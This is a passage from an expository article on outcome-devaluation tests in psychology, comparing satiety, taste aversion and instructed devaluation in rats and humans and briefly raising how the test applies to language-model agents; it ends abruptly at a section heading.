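# Instructed and experienced outcome devaluation: what telling a person or a language-model agent that an outcome is worthless can test

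## The devaluation test and the difference between tasting and being told

Outcome devaluation is a procedure in experimental psychology for testing whether an animal or a person performs an action for the sake of its outcome. The experimenter trains an action that earns some outcome, such as a lever press that earns a food pellet, then lowers the value of that outcome and checks whether the action becomes less frequent. Psychologists at the University of Cambridge developed the test with rats around 1980. Others have since adapted it for people, often by telling the participant that something worth points a minute ago is now worth nothing.

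Two different processes could make a hungry rat press a lever for food. The press may be a goal-directed action, which the rat performs because it expects a certain outcome and currently values it. Or it may be a habit, a response that a cue triggers because of past reward, whatever the outcome is now worth. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, give the example of a person who means to visit a friend at the weekend but drives to work instead. As long as the rat still values the food, we can't tell which process is responsible by watching it press.

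### Training, spoiling and testing

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type regardless of what they did. In the first experiment the rats received the two foods on separate days, and in the second the foods alternated within each session. Adams and Dickinson then used lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, to give one group an aversion to the food they had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, recount that the rats ate less of the pellets over several pairings with the illness. When the rats could press the lever again, this time without receiving any food, those with an aversion to the earned food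 pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food.

The free food controls for the general effects of sickness. A rat that has recently been ill might press less because it feels weak, or because food as such has lost its appeal. But both groups had been ill and now avoided one food, and they differed in whether pressing had ever produced that food. Adams and Dickinson also ran a later stage in which pressing was rewarded again, and it confirmed that the two aversions were of comparable strength. Without that check, a weaker aversion could explain why the control rats pressed more.

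Experimenters also spoil the food away from the lever because, if a rat pressed, ate and then fell ill, the illness could reduce pressing simply by punishing it. In this design, the rat never receives a bad pellet for pressing. It learns on one occasion that pressing brings this pellet, and on another that the pellet is bad. For pressing to fall selectively, the rat has to combine these two facts.

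De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, give two conditions for goal-directed action. The agent must have learned which action earns which outcome, and it must be able to evaluate the outcome in light of its current needs and use that evaluation in deciding whether to act. A rat will keep pressing a lever if it hates the pellets but has never connected them with the lever, or if it knows the lever brings pellets but has not registered that they have gone bad. A habit needs neither condition, because the sight of the lever triggers the press regardless of the pellet.

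A selective fall in pressing is more informative than continued pressing, because it is hard to explain unless both conditions hold. Habit is only one of many possible causes of continued pressing. Watson and colleagues point out that the subject may be confused, may not have learned the associations yet, or may be exploring, which becomes more likely once it notices that pressing no longer produces rewards. It may also want something that the experimenter has not devalued. They use an example from the psychologist De Houwer, in which regular cinema-goers eat stale popcorn. The cinema-goers may do this out of habit, or they may feel that popcorn, stale or fresh, completes an evening at the cinema, in which case eating it still serves a goal. Very long training was the classic way to produce persistent pressing in rats, but it has mostly failed to do so in people.

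### Why no food arrives during the test

Psychologists call a test without outcomes an extinction test. If the pellets kept coming, even a rat acting purely from habit would press less after tasting one, because a response weakens when something nasty follows it. The test would then measure what the rat learned during the test.

An experiment by Balleine and colleagues shows how easily this could mislead. They trained sixteen thirsty rats on a two-step sequence for sugar water. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. Eight of the rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards. The other eight received it six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off the sugar water. In an extinction test the next day, the rats with the aversion performed the second step less than the others, but the first step just as often. Two days after that,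 the experimenters let the sequence earn sugar water again. The groups began at similar rates, and then the rats with the aversion quickly cut back on both steps. Someone who saw only the totals from this last session would have concluded that the aversion had guided the first step from the start.

When the outcome is withheld during the test, every animal eventually stops pressing, so the gap between responding for a devalued food and for a valued one is often widest early in the test and shrinks as both rates approach zero. Watson and colleagues warn that the length of the period analysed can bias the result, with a short period favouring a finding of goal-directed action and a long one favouring a finding of no difference. They want researchers to publish both response rates over time. Experimenters also have to reward only some responses during training, because a response that was rewarded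 every time declines too fast in extinction to measure.

Researchers use the test to measure devaluation sensitivity, which is how much responding falls for the devalued outcome compared with a still-valued one. Human studies often subtract the number of responses for devalued outcomes from the number for valued ones. A subject who responds more overall can produce a larger difference for that reason alone, so Watson and colleagues advise correcting the score for overall response rate.

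### Devaluation by contact

Experienced devaluation lowers the value of an outcome through contact with it. The two common methods are taste aversion and satiety. In the satiety method, the subject eats one food until it wants no more of it. Satiety wears off, so the same animal can be tested twice, with the other food devalued the second time.

The satiety test in *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* is typical of current practice. Rats that had learned one action for grain pellets and another for sucrose pellets spent an hour in a feeding cage with 15 grams of one of the two. They then went straight into a ten-minute extinction test with both actions available. Afterward they had ten minutes with both foods, and the experimenters measured how much they ate of each to check whether the treatment had worked. The experimenters devalued the other food before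 a second test.

Fullness in general could also reduce pressing, and *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a control for this. On one day the mice filled up for 45 minutes on the flavour of liquid food they had earned in training, and on another day they filled up on a different flavour. The amounts they drank did not differ, but mice with only brief training pressed the lever less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. Researchers have also run satiety tests on people, using snacks and, as de Wit and colleagues note, cigarettes for smokers.

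### Devaluation by statement

Instructed devaluation lowers the value of an outcome by telling the participant something about it, for instance that it now earns nothing or costs money. The task in *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* broadly follows the rat experiment. Participants use a joystick to tilt an on-screen vending machine left or right, and learn which tilt yields which outcome. They must answer six test questions in a row correctly to continue. The experimenter then tells them that one outcome is now worth fewer credits, and for a fixed period they tilt the machine freely, with no feedback. Clearly preferring the tilt that yields the still-valued outcome counts as intact goal-directed action. The slips-of-action task, a speeded test in which participants must withhold trained responses for devalued outcomes, also relies on instruction.

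Part of the original logic still holds after this change. The instruction mentions an outcome but not the tilts, so a participant who chooses correctly must have remembered which tilt produced which outcome, which is action-outcome knowledge, as in the rat. The problem is the other condition, current evaluation. When a participant hears that an outcome is worth fewer credits, what they stand to gain changes, but the participant also learns which choice the experimenter now considers right. Someone who does not care about credits and only wants to cooperate will tilt the machine the same way as someone who wants as many credits as possible.

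Participants are in a good position to pick up such hints because, as Watson and colleagues observe, they know that they are in a psychological experiment about learning and memory, and the instructions alert them to the start of a new phase. Watson and colleagues' own concern is that this may prompt people to think about consequences and so hide any habits. Some instructions go beyond hints and state the task outright. In one experiment by de Wit and colleagues, people had learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to either wrist. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants that this wrist would receive no more shocks and that their only task was to avoid shocks to the other. A participant who stopped pressing the unnecessary pedal may have lost interest in it because the threat was gone, but the experimenters had also just described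 the task in a way that left that pedal out.

Satiety changes the value of the food without telling the subject what to do. A rat that has eaten its fill of sucrose pellets doesn't know that anyone expects it to press less. People are a harder case because they can guess why a psychologist has just offered them so much of one snack, but they lose their appetite for it whether or not they guess the reason.

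Participants who are told that an outcome is worthless may change their behaviour because they no longer value the outcome or because they are complying with what the statement implied, and the behaviour is the same either way. These causes are harder to separate in a language-model agent, which is a language model that acts over several steps and reads the results of its actions. Such an agent has no appetite to satisfy, developers train it to follow written instructions, and the easiest way to devalue its goal is to write in its prompt that the goal is now worthless.

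### Knowing that an outcome is bad, and wanting it less

Experiments on rats give some reason to think that it matters how a subject learns that an outcome is worth less. Dickinson's group found that after a single pairing of sugar water with illness, rats kept pressing for it unless they had tasted it again in the meantime. *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation* (Lopez and Paredes-Olay, 1999) reports that greater thirst raised pressing for a drink only in rats that had already tasted the drink while very thirsty. Rescorla, however, found that one pairing with illness reduced the action that had earned the food, even without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues try to reconcile these findings by how far the action is from the food. In their two-step task, a second taste reduced the first step but made no difference to the step just before the drink.

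Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday. According to the lecture notes *Preference vs Aversion*, he ate watermelon for the first time, drank red wine soon afterwards and was mildly ill. The next day he was thirsty and walked back to the melon stall. He discovered that he could no longer stand watermelon only when he saw the slices and managed a bite. The illness had already changed his taste for it, but his decision to walk to the stall was still based on its old value.

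Knowing an outcome's value and wanting the outcome accordingly may therefore be separate, although Rescorla's result is a reason not to treat this separation as a general rule. Dickinson's body had changed before his plans did, whereas a participant told that an outcome is worthless can revise a plan at once, without any change in appetite. The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Bodily state | Belief about the outcome | Perceived task demand |
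|---|---|---|---|
| Satiety | Changes: the subject is full, and tired of that food | Changes through eating | None stated, though a person may guess one |
| Taste aversion | Changes: the food now disgusts the subject | Changes on contact, sometimes only at a second taste | None stated, though a person may guess one |
| Instruction | No direct change | Changes at once, if the participant believes the statement | Changes: the statement implies which response is correct |

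## Wording the devaluation: what human participants are told

In published studies where participants are told that an outcome has lost its value, experimenters differ in how much else they say. Some announce only the new value. Others add a rule for responding or name the best response, which leaves participants less to work out.

In an invented task that illustrates the differences, a shape appears on a screen and the participant presses a left or right key. Pressing left for a circle earns a picture of a cherry, pressing right for a square earns a lemon, and pressing left for a triangle earns a plum. Each fruit is worth ten points, the wrong key earns nothing, and every press deducts one point. After training, the experimenter makes cherries worthless. The participant should now press neither key for the circle and respond as before to the square and triangle.

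### Announcing only the value

If the experimenter says only that cherries are now worth nothing, and doesn't say to stop pressing, the participant has to remember that responding to the circle brings a cherry, and then realise that pressing would lose a point and earn nothing.

Suetani, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning in a proportion of individuals*, came close to this minimum with the vending-machine task described earlier. They told participants that counterfeiters were targeting one of the tokens, which made it less valuable, and that their choices in the next stage would determine their pay. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, similarly told participants that gold would now reduce their money, and left them to draw the conclusion.

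In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) devalued one colour of coin by preventing participants from keeping any more of it, without changing its face value. The 90 online participants played two interleaved games, one for gold coins and one for silver, each worth 25 cents. In both games they chose between two abstract pictures, and every choice cost one cent. The instructions explained that coins went into a container of the matching colour, and that once a container was full, participants could keep no more coins of that colour. After 200 trials the experimenters stopped showing the results of choices. Four trials later, a screen showed that one container was full. Participants then had ten more trials of each game and could let any of them pass without choosing.

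A participant who wanted money should have sat out the game whose container was full, since each choice there now cost a cent. But the announcement didn't mention choices, so participants had to infer that coins for a full container were worthless and that the game was therefore not worth playing.

Before these last trials, Gillan and colleagues checked that participants had understood the announcement. They gave them four seconds to click on as many coins as they liked from a display of ten gold and ten silver ones. On average, people took 5.41 of the coins they could still keep and 0.6 of the others. This check is the counterpart of offering a rat both foods after the test to see which it eats. It requires no memory of the games, because the coins are in plain view. It also can't distinguish people who didn't want the worthless coins from people who left them alone only because they wished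 to do the task properly.

Many participants who passed this check kept playing for the useless coin. Scores on the final trials clustered around two values. Some people stopped completely in the devalued game and continued in the other, while others responded equally often in both. How selectively people had collected coins did not predict which pattern they showed.

Gillan and colleagues also noticed that participants in their first experiment could respond correctly without using anything they had learned from their choices. A gold or silver border surrounded the screen in each game, and the instructions had explained what it meant, so a participant could see a gold border, remember that the gold container was full and decide not to play. The experimenters prevented this in a second experiment with 95 new participants, who played a single game in which one picture usually led to gold coins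 and the other to silver. Choosing was free, but participants could not sit out. They received the same announcement as in the first experiment when a container filled up. To respond correctly, they now had to switch to the picture that usually led to the other coin, which required knowing where each picture led.

### Adding a rule

The slips-of-action task also tells participants how to respond when an outcome loses value. Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues (2016), in *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions*, ran a typical version with 28 adults. On each of 96 training trials, participants saw a closed box with one of six animals on the front and opened it with a left or right key. The correct key revealed a different animal and points, and the wrong key revealed an empty box. Each animal on the front was paired with its own animal inside. The left key was correct for three boxes and the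 right key for the other three. By the last training block, participants chose the correct key 97.6% of the time.

The slips-of-action test consisted of nine blocks of twelve trials. Each block began with a five-second screen showing all six animals from inside the boxes, two of them crossed out. Closed boxes then appeared one at a time for 1,000 milliseconds each, with 1,000 milliseconds in between. The instruction was to press the correct key as fast as possible if the animal inside was still valuable, and to do nothing if that animal had been crossed out. Every box appeared twice per block. The crossed-out pair changed between blocks, and each animal was devalued in three of the nine. This made 36 trials with a devalued outcome and 72 with a valued one. Participants got no feedback on individual trials and saw only their total points at the end.

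The participants responded on 82.2% of valued trials and 15.8% of devalued trials, an average devaluation sensitivity of about 66 percentage points. Three people had a sensitivity around zero or below, mainly because they rarely responded even when the outcome was valuable. Their results elsewhere in the experiment were also odd, and Sjoerds and colleagues concluded that they had not been paying attention or had misunderstood the task.

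In the invented task, this wording would be "Cherries are worthless. Do not press when a shape would bring a worthless fruit." The participant still has to remember that the circle brings a cherry, but no longer has to decide whether a cherry is worth a press. They also don't need to think of the cross as a loss of value, because the same responses would be correct if the experimenter had said that a cross meant "forbidden".

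It therefore matters whether responding for a crossed-out outcome loses points or just earns none. Sjoerds and colleagues describe it one way in one place and the other way in another. If a response just earns nothing, someone who cares only about points has no reason to hold back except the rule. If it loses points, they would hold back even without the rule. In *Causal role of the inferolateral prefrontal cortex in balancing goal-directed and habitual control of behavior* (2018), participants lost two points for every such response, and de Wit and colleagues deducted coins in a version that announced a stock market crash.

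The cross devalues only the points. In *Stimulus Control Over Action for Food in Obese versus Healthy-weight Individuals*, Watson, Wiers and colleagues (2017) used pictures of potato chips, chocolate, lettuce and courgette, and had participants taste all four foods shortly before the test. A cross through the potato chips meant that responding for them would lose points, but it did not make participants like potato chips less.

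In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) put a similar rule into a story. Participants played a character called Sam, who volunteered for four organisations, each shown as a coloured building. Two organisations gave Sam time in nature and two gave him time with people. For each building, participants learned whether Sam should phone or cycle over. After six days and 1,440 training trials, they were told that Sam was bored with, say, nature, and that to avoid losing points they should not respond to the organisations linked to it.

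To follow this rule, participants had to remember what each building led to, and many had partly forgotten. They answered 93% of questions about this correctly at the start of training but only 79% just before the test, although they had been choosing correctly between phone and bicycle about 96% of the time. Rafei and colleagues corrected the mistakes before starting the test. Even so, people who had remembered less tended to distinguish less between valued and devalued outcomes, though this correlation was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded two participants who did the opposite of what they were told. Some apparent habits in this task may be failures to remember which building went with which outcome.

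### Naming the best response

Stein, Ruge and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain and goal-directed behavior*, also told participants which key to press. Participants lay in a brain scanner and played eight slot machines in a virtual casino. Each machine was marked with its own shape and had a left and a right lever. The correct lever produced a chip showing either a house or a face, followed by a payout of 10 or 100 virtual dollars. Every trial cost five dollars, but participants got it back if they pulled the wrong lever.

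In some blocks, participants saw a notice that counterfeit chips were circulating and that the casino would no longer exchange certain chips, such as those with houses. Pulling the correct lever on a house machine would then cost five dollars and produce a worthless chip, and doing nothing would also cost five dollars. The best option was to pull the wrong lever and get the money back. Participants could have worked this out from the payoffs, but the experimenters told them beforehand and explained why.

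In the invented task, with the payoffs changed to match, the wording would be: "Cherries are worthless. When a shape would bring a cherry, press the other key." This requires more memory than the slips-of-action rule, because the participant needs to know both which fruit the circle brings and which key normally earns it, but less judgement, because the experimenters have already compared the options.

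After the exclusions described below, participants pulled the old lever on about 10% of the devalued trials on which they responded. They made errors on about 7% of the trials with a valuable chip. When Stein and colleagues offered them a direct choice between a house chip and a face chip, they picked the one that still had value 98.7% of the time. As in Rafei and colleagues' study, participants had learned the responses better than the outcomes. When they were asked about the machines before entering the scanner, they gave the correct lever 99% of the time and the correct chip 89% of the time.

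Stein and colleagues excluded two people from the analysis of devalued trials because they had not responded on 13 and 15 of the 16 trials, which suggested that they had not understood the instruction to press the other key. In a slips-of-action test, not responding on those trials would have been correct. These two people may well have known which machines produced worthless chips and concluded, as people usually do, that such chips were not worth a response. The casino's payoffs made not responding expensive, and the scoring had no category for people who withheld responses for this reason.

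### Unplugging the electrode

Experiments on avoidance can let participants see that something has changed. In the foot-pedal procedure from the first section, for example, the experimenter disconnects one of two shock electrodes. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) traces this method to two earlier studies and gives the standard interpretation that people who keep pressing for the disconnected wrist are acting from habit, because they are putting effort into following a rule that no longer applies.

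Participants who see the wire disconnected have more than the experimenter's word to go on, unlike those who are told that their chips are counterfeit. In *Persistent defensive reactivity during extensive avoidance training as a potential mechanism for the perpetuation of safety behaviors* (2024), the experimenter made sure participants clearly saw the disconnection, then asked how anxious they were and how likely they thought another shock was. Some doubt can remain, though. When de Wit and colleagues asked participants afterwards how sure they had been that the shock would not come, the average answer was about 85 out of 100. Pressing a pedal takes little effort, so a slightly doubtful person might reasonably keep doing it.

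Disconnecting an electrode still differs from letting a rat eat its fill, which devalues the food through experience. The participant has no new contact with the shock, and a shock to that wrist would hurt as much as ever. They learn that the shock cannot happen now, and hence that the pedal no longer prevents anything.

Researchers have told participants quite different things when disconnecting an electrode or earpiece. In the shock experiment, de Wit and colleagues restated the whole task, as described earlier. In a second experiment, they replaced the shocks with loud noises, removed one earpiece and told participants that the picture which used to predict a noise in that ear would no longer do so. The 2024 experimenters also told participants about the symbol belonging to the disconnected electrode. In the noise and 2024 experiments, participants still had to remember which picture or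 symbol was meant if they heard only a description, such as "the picture that predicted a noise in your left ear", but not if the experimenter pointed to it. In *Threat reversal learning and avoidance habits in generalised anxiety disorder* (2022), the experimenters even said that avoidance responses were no longer required, so a participant could stop pressing for the disconnected side without thinking about shocks.

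According to the review *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* (2025), some later studies use harsh sounds such as human screams, partly because they can be delivered remotely. A remote experimenter cannot pull out a plug in front of the participant, so the devaluation probably again depends more on the statement.

### What is left to remember

The table uses the invented task again to show what a participant needs when the circle appears. The last two announcements name the circle itself, as announcements in some of the avoidance experiments may have done.

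| Announcement | Facts to retrieve from training | Conclusion left to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| "Cherries are worthless." | The circle brings a cherry; a press costs a point | The press is not worth making |
| "Cherries are worthless. Do not press for a worthless fruit." | The circle brings a cherry | None: apply the rule |
| "Cherries are worthless. When a shape would bring one, press the other key." | The circle brings a cherry; its usual key is the left one | None: apply the rule |
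| "The circle no longer brings anything of value." | A press costs a point | The press is not worth making |
| "Do not press for the circle." | None | None |

A correct response depends more on action-outcome knowledge when the announcement says less about the action. The bare rule in the last row requires no such knowledge, because a participant could obey it without having noticed that the game involved fruit. Sjoerds and colleagues used such a rule in a control test, where they put the crosses on the animals outside the boxes. Rafei and colleagues gave another kind of bare rule to a second group of participants who had received the same training. They told this group that two of the organisations now preferred the other method of contact, and had them practise the new responses until they got more than 80% right. The correct response no longer depended on what the organisations offered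 Sam.

Brief descriptions in published papers can leave it unclear whether participants were told which outcomes had lost their value or which cues to avoid. According to *Impairments in reinforcement learning do not explain enhanced habit formation in cocaine use disorder* (2019), the experimenters announced that responding for some of the animal pictures had lost its value and told participants not to choose them, but animals served as both cues and outcomes in this task. Participants had to remember what each cue led to if the instruction referred to the outcomes, but only had to recognise the cues if it referred to those. Researchers who use instructed devaluation should publish the exact wording and the accompanying screens.

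What participants need to know depends on the cue on the screen as well as the wording. Each shape in the invented task goes with only one fruit, so a participant could withhold a response by remembering that circles mean cherries, without remembering which key produces a cherry. Stein and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own task, where a participant could start to expect a house or a face as soon as the machine's shape appeared, before choosing a lever.

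When the cues are removed, participants can't reliably follow even an openly stated rule without knowing which key earned which outcome. Before their slips-of-action test, Sjoerds and colleagues gave participants 36 trials with two open boxes, one containing a crossed-out animal and the other a valuable one. Participants had to press the key that had earned the valuable animal during training, and they got 88.4% right. In *Neural determinants of human goal-directed vs. habitual action control and their relation to trait motivation* (2017), the experimenters told participants that one of the two fruits on the screen had come from the left key and the other from the right, but not which was which.

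A participant can also turn an informative announcement into a bare rule. On hearing that cherries are worthless, they may think of the circle straight away, decide to ignore circles and not think about cherries again. They would then have used their knowledge of the outcome only once, before the test began. Sjoerds and colleagues make this harder by changing the crossed-out animals in every block, although five seconds may be long enough to translate two animals into two boxes. Stein and colleagues' participants would have had to translate each type of chip into four different shapes. The translation was much easier in de Wit and colleagues' shock experiment, because the warning for each wrist always appeared on that wrist's side of the screen. The researchers suspected that participants could ignore one side after the researchers disconnected its electrode.

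## Choosing between words, satiety and bad taste: how the results differ

An experimenter can devalue a snack by telling people that it no longer counts, feeding it to them until they are tired of it, or making it taste bad. Most of the evidence on how these methods differ comes from experiments designed to test whether people, like rats, keep responding for a devalued outcome after enough training, not to compare the methods. The experimenters used different methods, and the share of people who stopped responding varied widely.

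### One day of pressing or three

In 2009 Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty published an experiment in which longer training seemed to turn people's actions into habits. Participants lay in a brain scanner and saw one abstract picture at a time, with a sign showing which key to press. One picture meant they could earn M&Ms, and another meant Fritos. They could press as often as they liked, which makes this a free-operant task. A snack became available every ten seconds on average, and the next press earned it, so pressing faster earned few extra snacks.

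Sixteen people trained for one day to press keys for snacks, and fifteen trained for three days. Each then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and took a test on the keys without rewards. According to de Wit and colleagues, the one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

De Wit and colleagues tried to repeat this twice, outside a scanner. In Experiment 3A, in New York, 64 people fasted for six hours before each session. To devalue a snack, the experimenter kept refilling the bowl until the participant wanted no more. By then the three-day group had pressed 8,642 times on average and the one-day group 1,897 times, but both groups reacted to the devaluation in much the same way. Pressing for the sated snack fell by 0.24 presses per second in the one-day group and 0.40 in the three-day group. Pressing for the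 other snack rose by 0.42 in the one-day group and 0.44 in the three-day group.

These changes are statistically reliable but small. Judging by the total number of presses, people had pressed roughly 2.5 to 3 times a second during training, so they kept up most of their pressing for the sated snack.

Experiment 3B, in Amsterdam, used popcorn instead of Fritos and let 51 participants eat while watching a comedy show. Pressing for the sated snack fell further, by 1.1 presses per second (perhaps a third of the training rate) after one day of training and by 1.65 (perhaps half) after three. Again, the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

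Pool, Gera and colleagues, in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control* (2022), then ran the experiment in Pasadena, Hamburg, Sydney and Tel Aviv, with two samples from Pasadena. Tricomi and Balleine were among the co-authors, and the team registered its main analyses in advance. In all five samples, eating one snack to satiety reduced hunger, and participants then found that snack less pleasant and pressed less for it, relative to the other snack. Training for three days rather than one made no detectable difference in any sample, including the Pasadena sample that lay flat and listened to recorded scanner noise. When Pool and colleagues combined their data with those of the earlier studies, 402 people in all, the standardised effect of devaluation was 0.54 after one day and 0.41 after three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

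The averages combined two groups of participants. Pool and colleagues scored each of their 306 participants on how much more their pressing had fallen for the sated snack than for the other one, then used a statistical procedure to look for groups among the scores. In one group, 94 people had reduced their pressing selectively for the sated snack. The other 212 had adjusted little or not at all. This second group made up about two thirds of both the people who trained for one day and those who trained for three.

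Pool and colleagues suggest that most of these 212 people were already acting from habit after a single day. If so, two more days of training could have changed few of them, which would explain why the length of training made no difference. They note that time-based reward schedules like this one produce habits quickly in rats. In 2023 Gera and colleagues repeated the experiment inside a scanner, as Tricomi had done. According to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, Gera's group found almost the same results, with no effect of training and a majority who did not adjust, and drew the same conclusion.

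Responding fell much further in De Wit and colleagues' other three experiments, which did not use satiety. After the experimenters disconnected an electrode, pedal presses to avoid a shock to that wrist fell by 74 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for the other wrist. After they removed an earpiece, presses to avoid the noise in that ear fell by 79 points, while presses for the other ear did not fall. In both experiments, practice ranged from 2 to 96 trials with each warning picture, with no clear effect on the result. In the slips-of-action experiment, where a fictional stock market crash devalued some coins, 43 people also responded mostly for the coins that had kept their value. They did equally well whether they had practised a picture 32 or 160 times.

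These tasks differ from the snack task in more than the method of devaluation. Each pedal press was a single response to a brief signal, whereas the snack task gave people twenty seconds to press as much as they liked. Another test in Amsterdam comes closer to comparing methods, because the same people took part in both halves.

### The same sated people, told what to do

After the ordinary test of Experiment 3B, de Wit and colleagues asked each participant which of the two snacks they still wanted to work for, and told them to respond only for that one. The two pictures from training then appeared 27 times each, for 800 milliseconds at a time, mixed with arrows that called for a left or right press. The screen no longer showed which key went with which picture. On average, participants pressed 22.45 times for the snack they preferred and 2.59 times for the other.

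Minutes earlier, after the same meal, these people had still pressed for the sated snack about once or twice a second, if the estimate from their training totals is right. The later test shows that most of them knew which picture went with which snack and could hold back when they had a reason to, so forgetting can't explain most of the earlier pressing.

The spread of the scores suggests that the success was even more complete than the averages imply. For the snack people did not prefer, the standard deviation was 7.78, three times the mean. We would expect about that much spread if five of the 51 participants pressed for that snack nearly every time and the rest almost never did. Those five may have mixed up the two pictures or misunderstood the rule.

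The experiment was not designed to test whether instructions work where satiety fails. Every participant took the free test first, so by the time of the instruction they had more practice and had already been through one test without snacks. The format had also changed from continuous pressing to one quick response per picture. Researchers expect this kind of time pressure to bring out habits, though, so it should have made people press more for the unwanted snack. Finally, the instruction made a rule out of a preference that the experimenters had asked people to name, without devaluing any snack.

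Before the rule, participants did not have to choose between the snacks. Someone who was tired of M&Ms but would happily eat a few more later could press for both and lose nothing. Under the rule, even a mild preference for popcorn became a reason never to press for M&Ms. The difference between 22.45 and 2.59 may therefore reflect the lack of a required choice in the free test more than how people respond to satiety.

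De Wit and colleagues also worry about a sentence in the ordinary instructions, which told participants that if they did not want any more of the snacks, "you don't have to continue pressing". Participants in both replications read this at the start of every training day, but those in Tricomi's original experiment read it only on the first day. Tricomi's one-day group therefore took the test on the same day they read it, and the three-day group took the test two days later. The one-day group may have cut back because they remembered that they could stop, and the three-day group may have carried on because they had forgotten.

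The same detail could explain why the replications failed, since daily reminders may have kept their three-day groups attentive to what they wanted. The Amsterdam experimenters repeated the full sentence to anyone who asked whether to keep pressing, while the others said only that participants could press as often or as little as they liked. De Wit and colleagues suspect that these differences are minor, and no experiment has tested them. Still, the satiety studies never relied on satiety alone, because participants had also read a sentence telling them what to do when they were full.

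### A message in place of a meal

In July 2026 Vázquez-Millán and colleagues published a version of the same free-operant task without any food. They suspected that many of the participants Pool's and Gera's teams had counted as habitual were still trying to earn the snack. A participant may want it for later, or may stop eating before they are full because they feel watched or want to go home. In de Wit's New York experiment, participants ate between 2.1 grams (about two M&Ms) and 143.8 grams during the devaluation. Participants also know that nobody will force them to eat what they earn.

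The new version kept the pictures, the self-paced pressing and the ten-second reward schedule, but participants earned images of diamonds and gold bars, each worth the same amount toward a payment of up to 15 euros. One group trained for two blocks in one day, and the other for twelve blocks over three days. All participants then had to show they knew which picture led to which reward. Of 123 students at the University of Málaga, 16 failed this check, leaving 107 for the analysis.

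Participants read that gold would now reduce their money, rated how pleasant they found each reward from −5 to 5, and then took a test without rewards.

Most people stopped or cut back sharply. The amount of training again made no significant difference to devaluation sensitivity. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had predicted that the grouping procedure would find a single group of people who responded to the change in value. It found two, with 71 people (66%) in the outcome-sensitive group and 36 in the other, the reverse of the proportions in the satiety studies. The sensitive group included 40 of the 52 people with three days of training and 31 of the 55 with one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training builds habits in this task. The researchers think the extra practice made the task clearer and the message less confusing.

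The comparison with Pool's 31% is only rough, because the procedure sets a new boundary between the groups for each dataset. If anything, the percentages understate the difference, since the less sensitive group in Málaga had about the same average score as the sensitive groups in the earlier studies. Some members of this less sensitive group never pressed for gold during the test, but the procedure classed them as insensitive because they had pressed so rarely in training that their score could hardly change.

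Partial eta squared, a common measure of effect size, avoids the grouping problem. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how large the effect of an outcome's value is relative to the unexplained variation. The table's values for de Wit and colleagues' experiments are calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | How the outcome lost value | Participants | Effect of value |
|---|---|---|---|
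| de Wit and colleagues, 3A | Satiety | 64 | 0.18 |
| de Wit and colleagues, 3B | Satiety | 51 | 0.37 |
| Pool and colleagues, five samples | Satiety | 306 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Vázquez-Millán and colleagues | Message that gold costs money | 107 | 0.71 |
| de Wit and colleagues, 3B, later test | Satiety, then a rule to respond only for the preferred snack | 51 | 0.69 |
| de Wit and colleagues, 2 | Announcement of a crash, with a rule not to respond | 43 | 0.66 |
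| de Wit and colleagues, 1A | Disconnected electrode and an explanation | 74 | 0.75 |
| de Wit and colleagues, 1B | Removed earpiece and an explanation | 72 | 0.88 |

Every value for satiety alone is below 0.5, and every value for a method that includes an explicit statement is above 0.6. The measure also depends on how much people differ, and free pressing varies more than single responses. The bottom four rows are therefore not directly comparable with the satiety studies. The Málaga experiment is the best match for them because it used nearly the same task.

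### Who still liked the devalued outcome

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues next asked whether the people who kept pressing were those for whom the devaluation had not worked. They measured devaluation efficacy as each participant's pleasantness rating for diamonds minus their rating for gold. The correlation between this difference and the change in pressing was 0.32. The less sensitive group still liked diamonds far better than gold, but they rated gold as less unpleasant than the sensitive group did.

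They then reanalysed the data from the satiety experiments. The more a person's liking for the sated snack had dropped relative to the other snack, the more selectively that person had cut back on pressing for it, with a correlation of 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.275 in Gera's. The drop in hunger did not predict the change in pressing in either study. In Gera's data, the people who had not adjusted their pressing liked the sated snack more after the meal than the people who had. In Pool's data, the two groups differed more in their liking for the other snack, which had dropped somewhat among the people who had not adjusted. The meal may have made both snacks less appealing to them, which would leave little reason to press for one more than the other.

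These correlations support the suspicion about satiety but leave most of the variation unexplained. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's rank order, and one of 0.32 for about 10%. The true correlations may be stronger, since one rating on a short scale measures only crudely how much someone likes a snack. But the data do not show that most of the 212 people in Pool's study kept pressing because they still liked what they had eaten.

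The correlation of 0.32 also does not concern satiety, because everyone in Málaga had read a message. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues treat these ratings as a sign of whether a person had understood it. A careful participant who reads that gold now costs money will rate gold as unpleasant and stop pressing for it, while one who skims the message may do neither. Differences in attention could therefore produce the correlation without any difference in what people wanted. So could differences in the wish to cooperate, because the message seems to imply that participants should rate gold low and avoid it.

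### Oranges, chocolate milk and ice water

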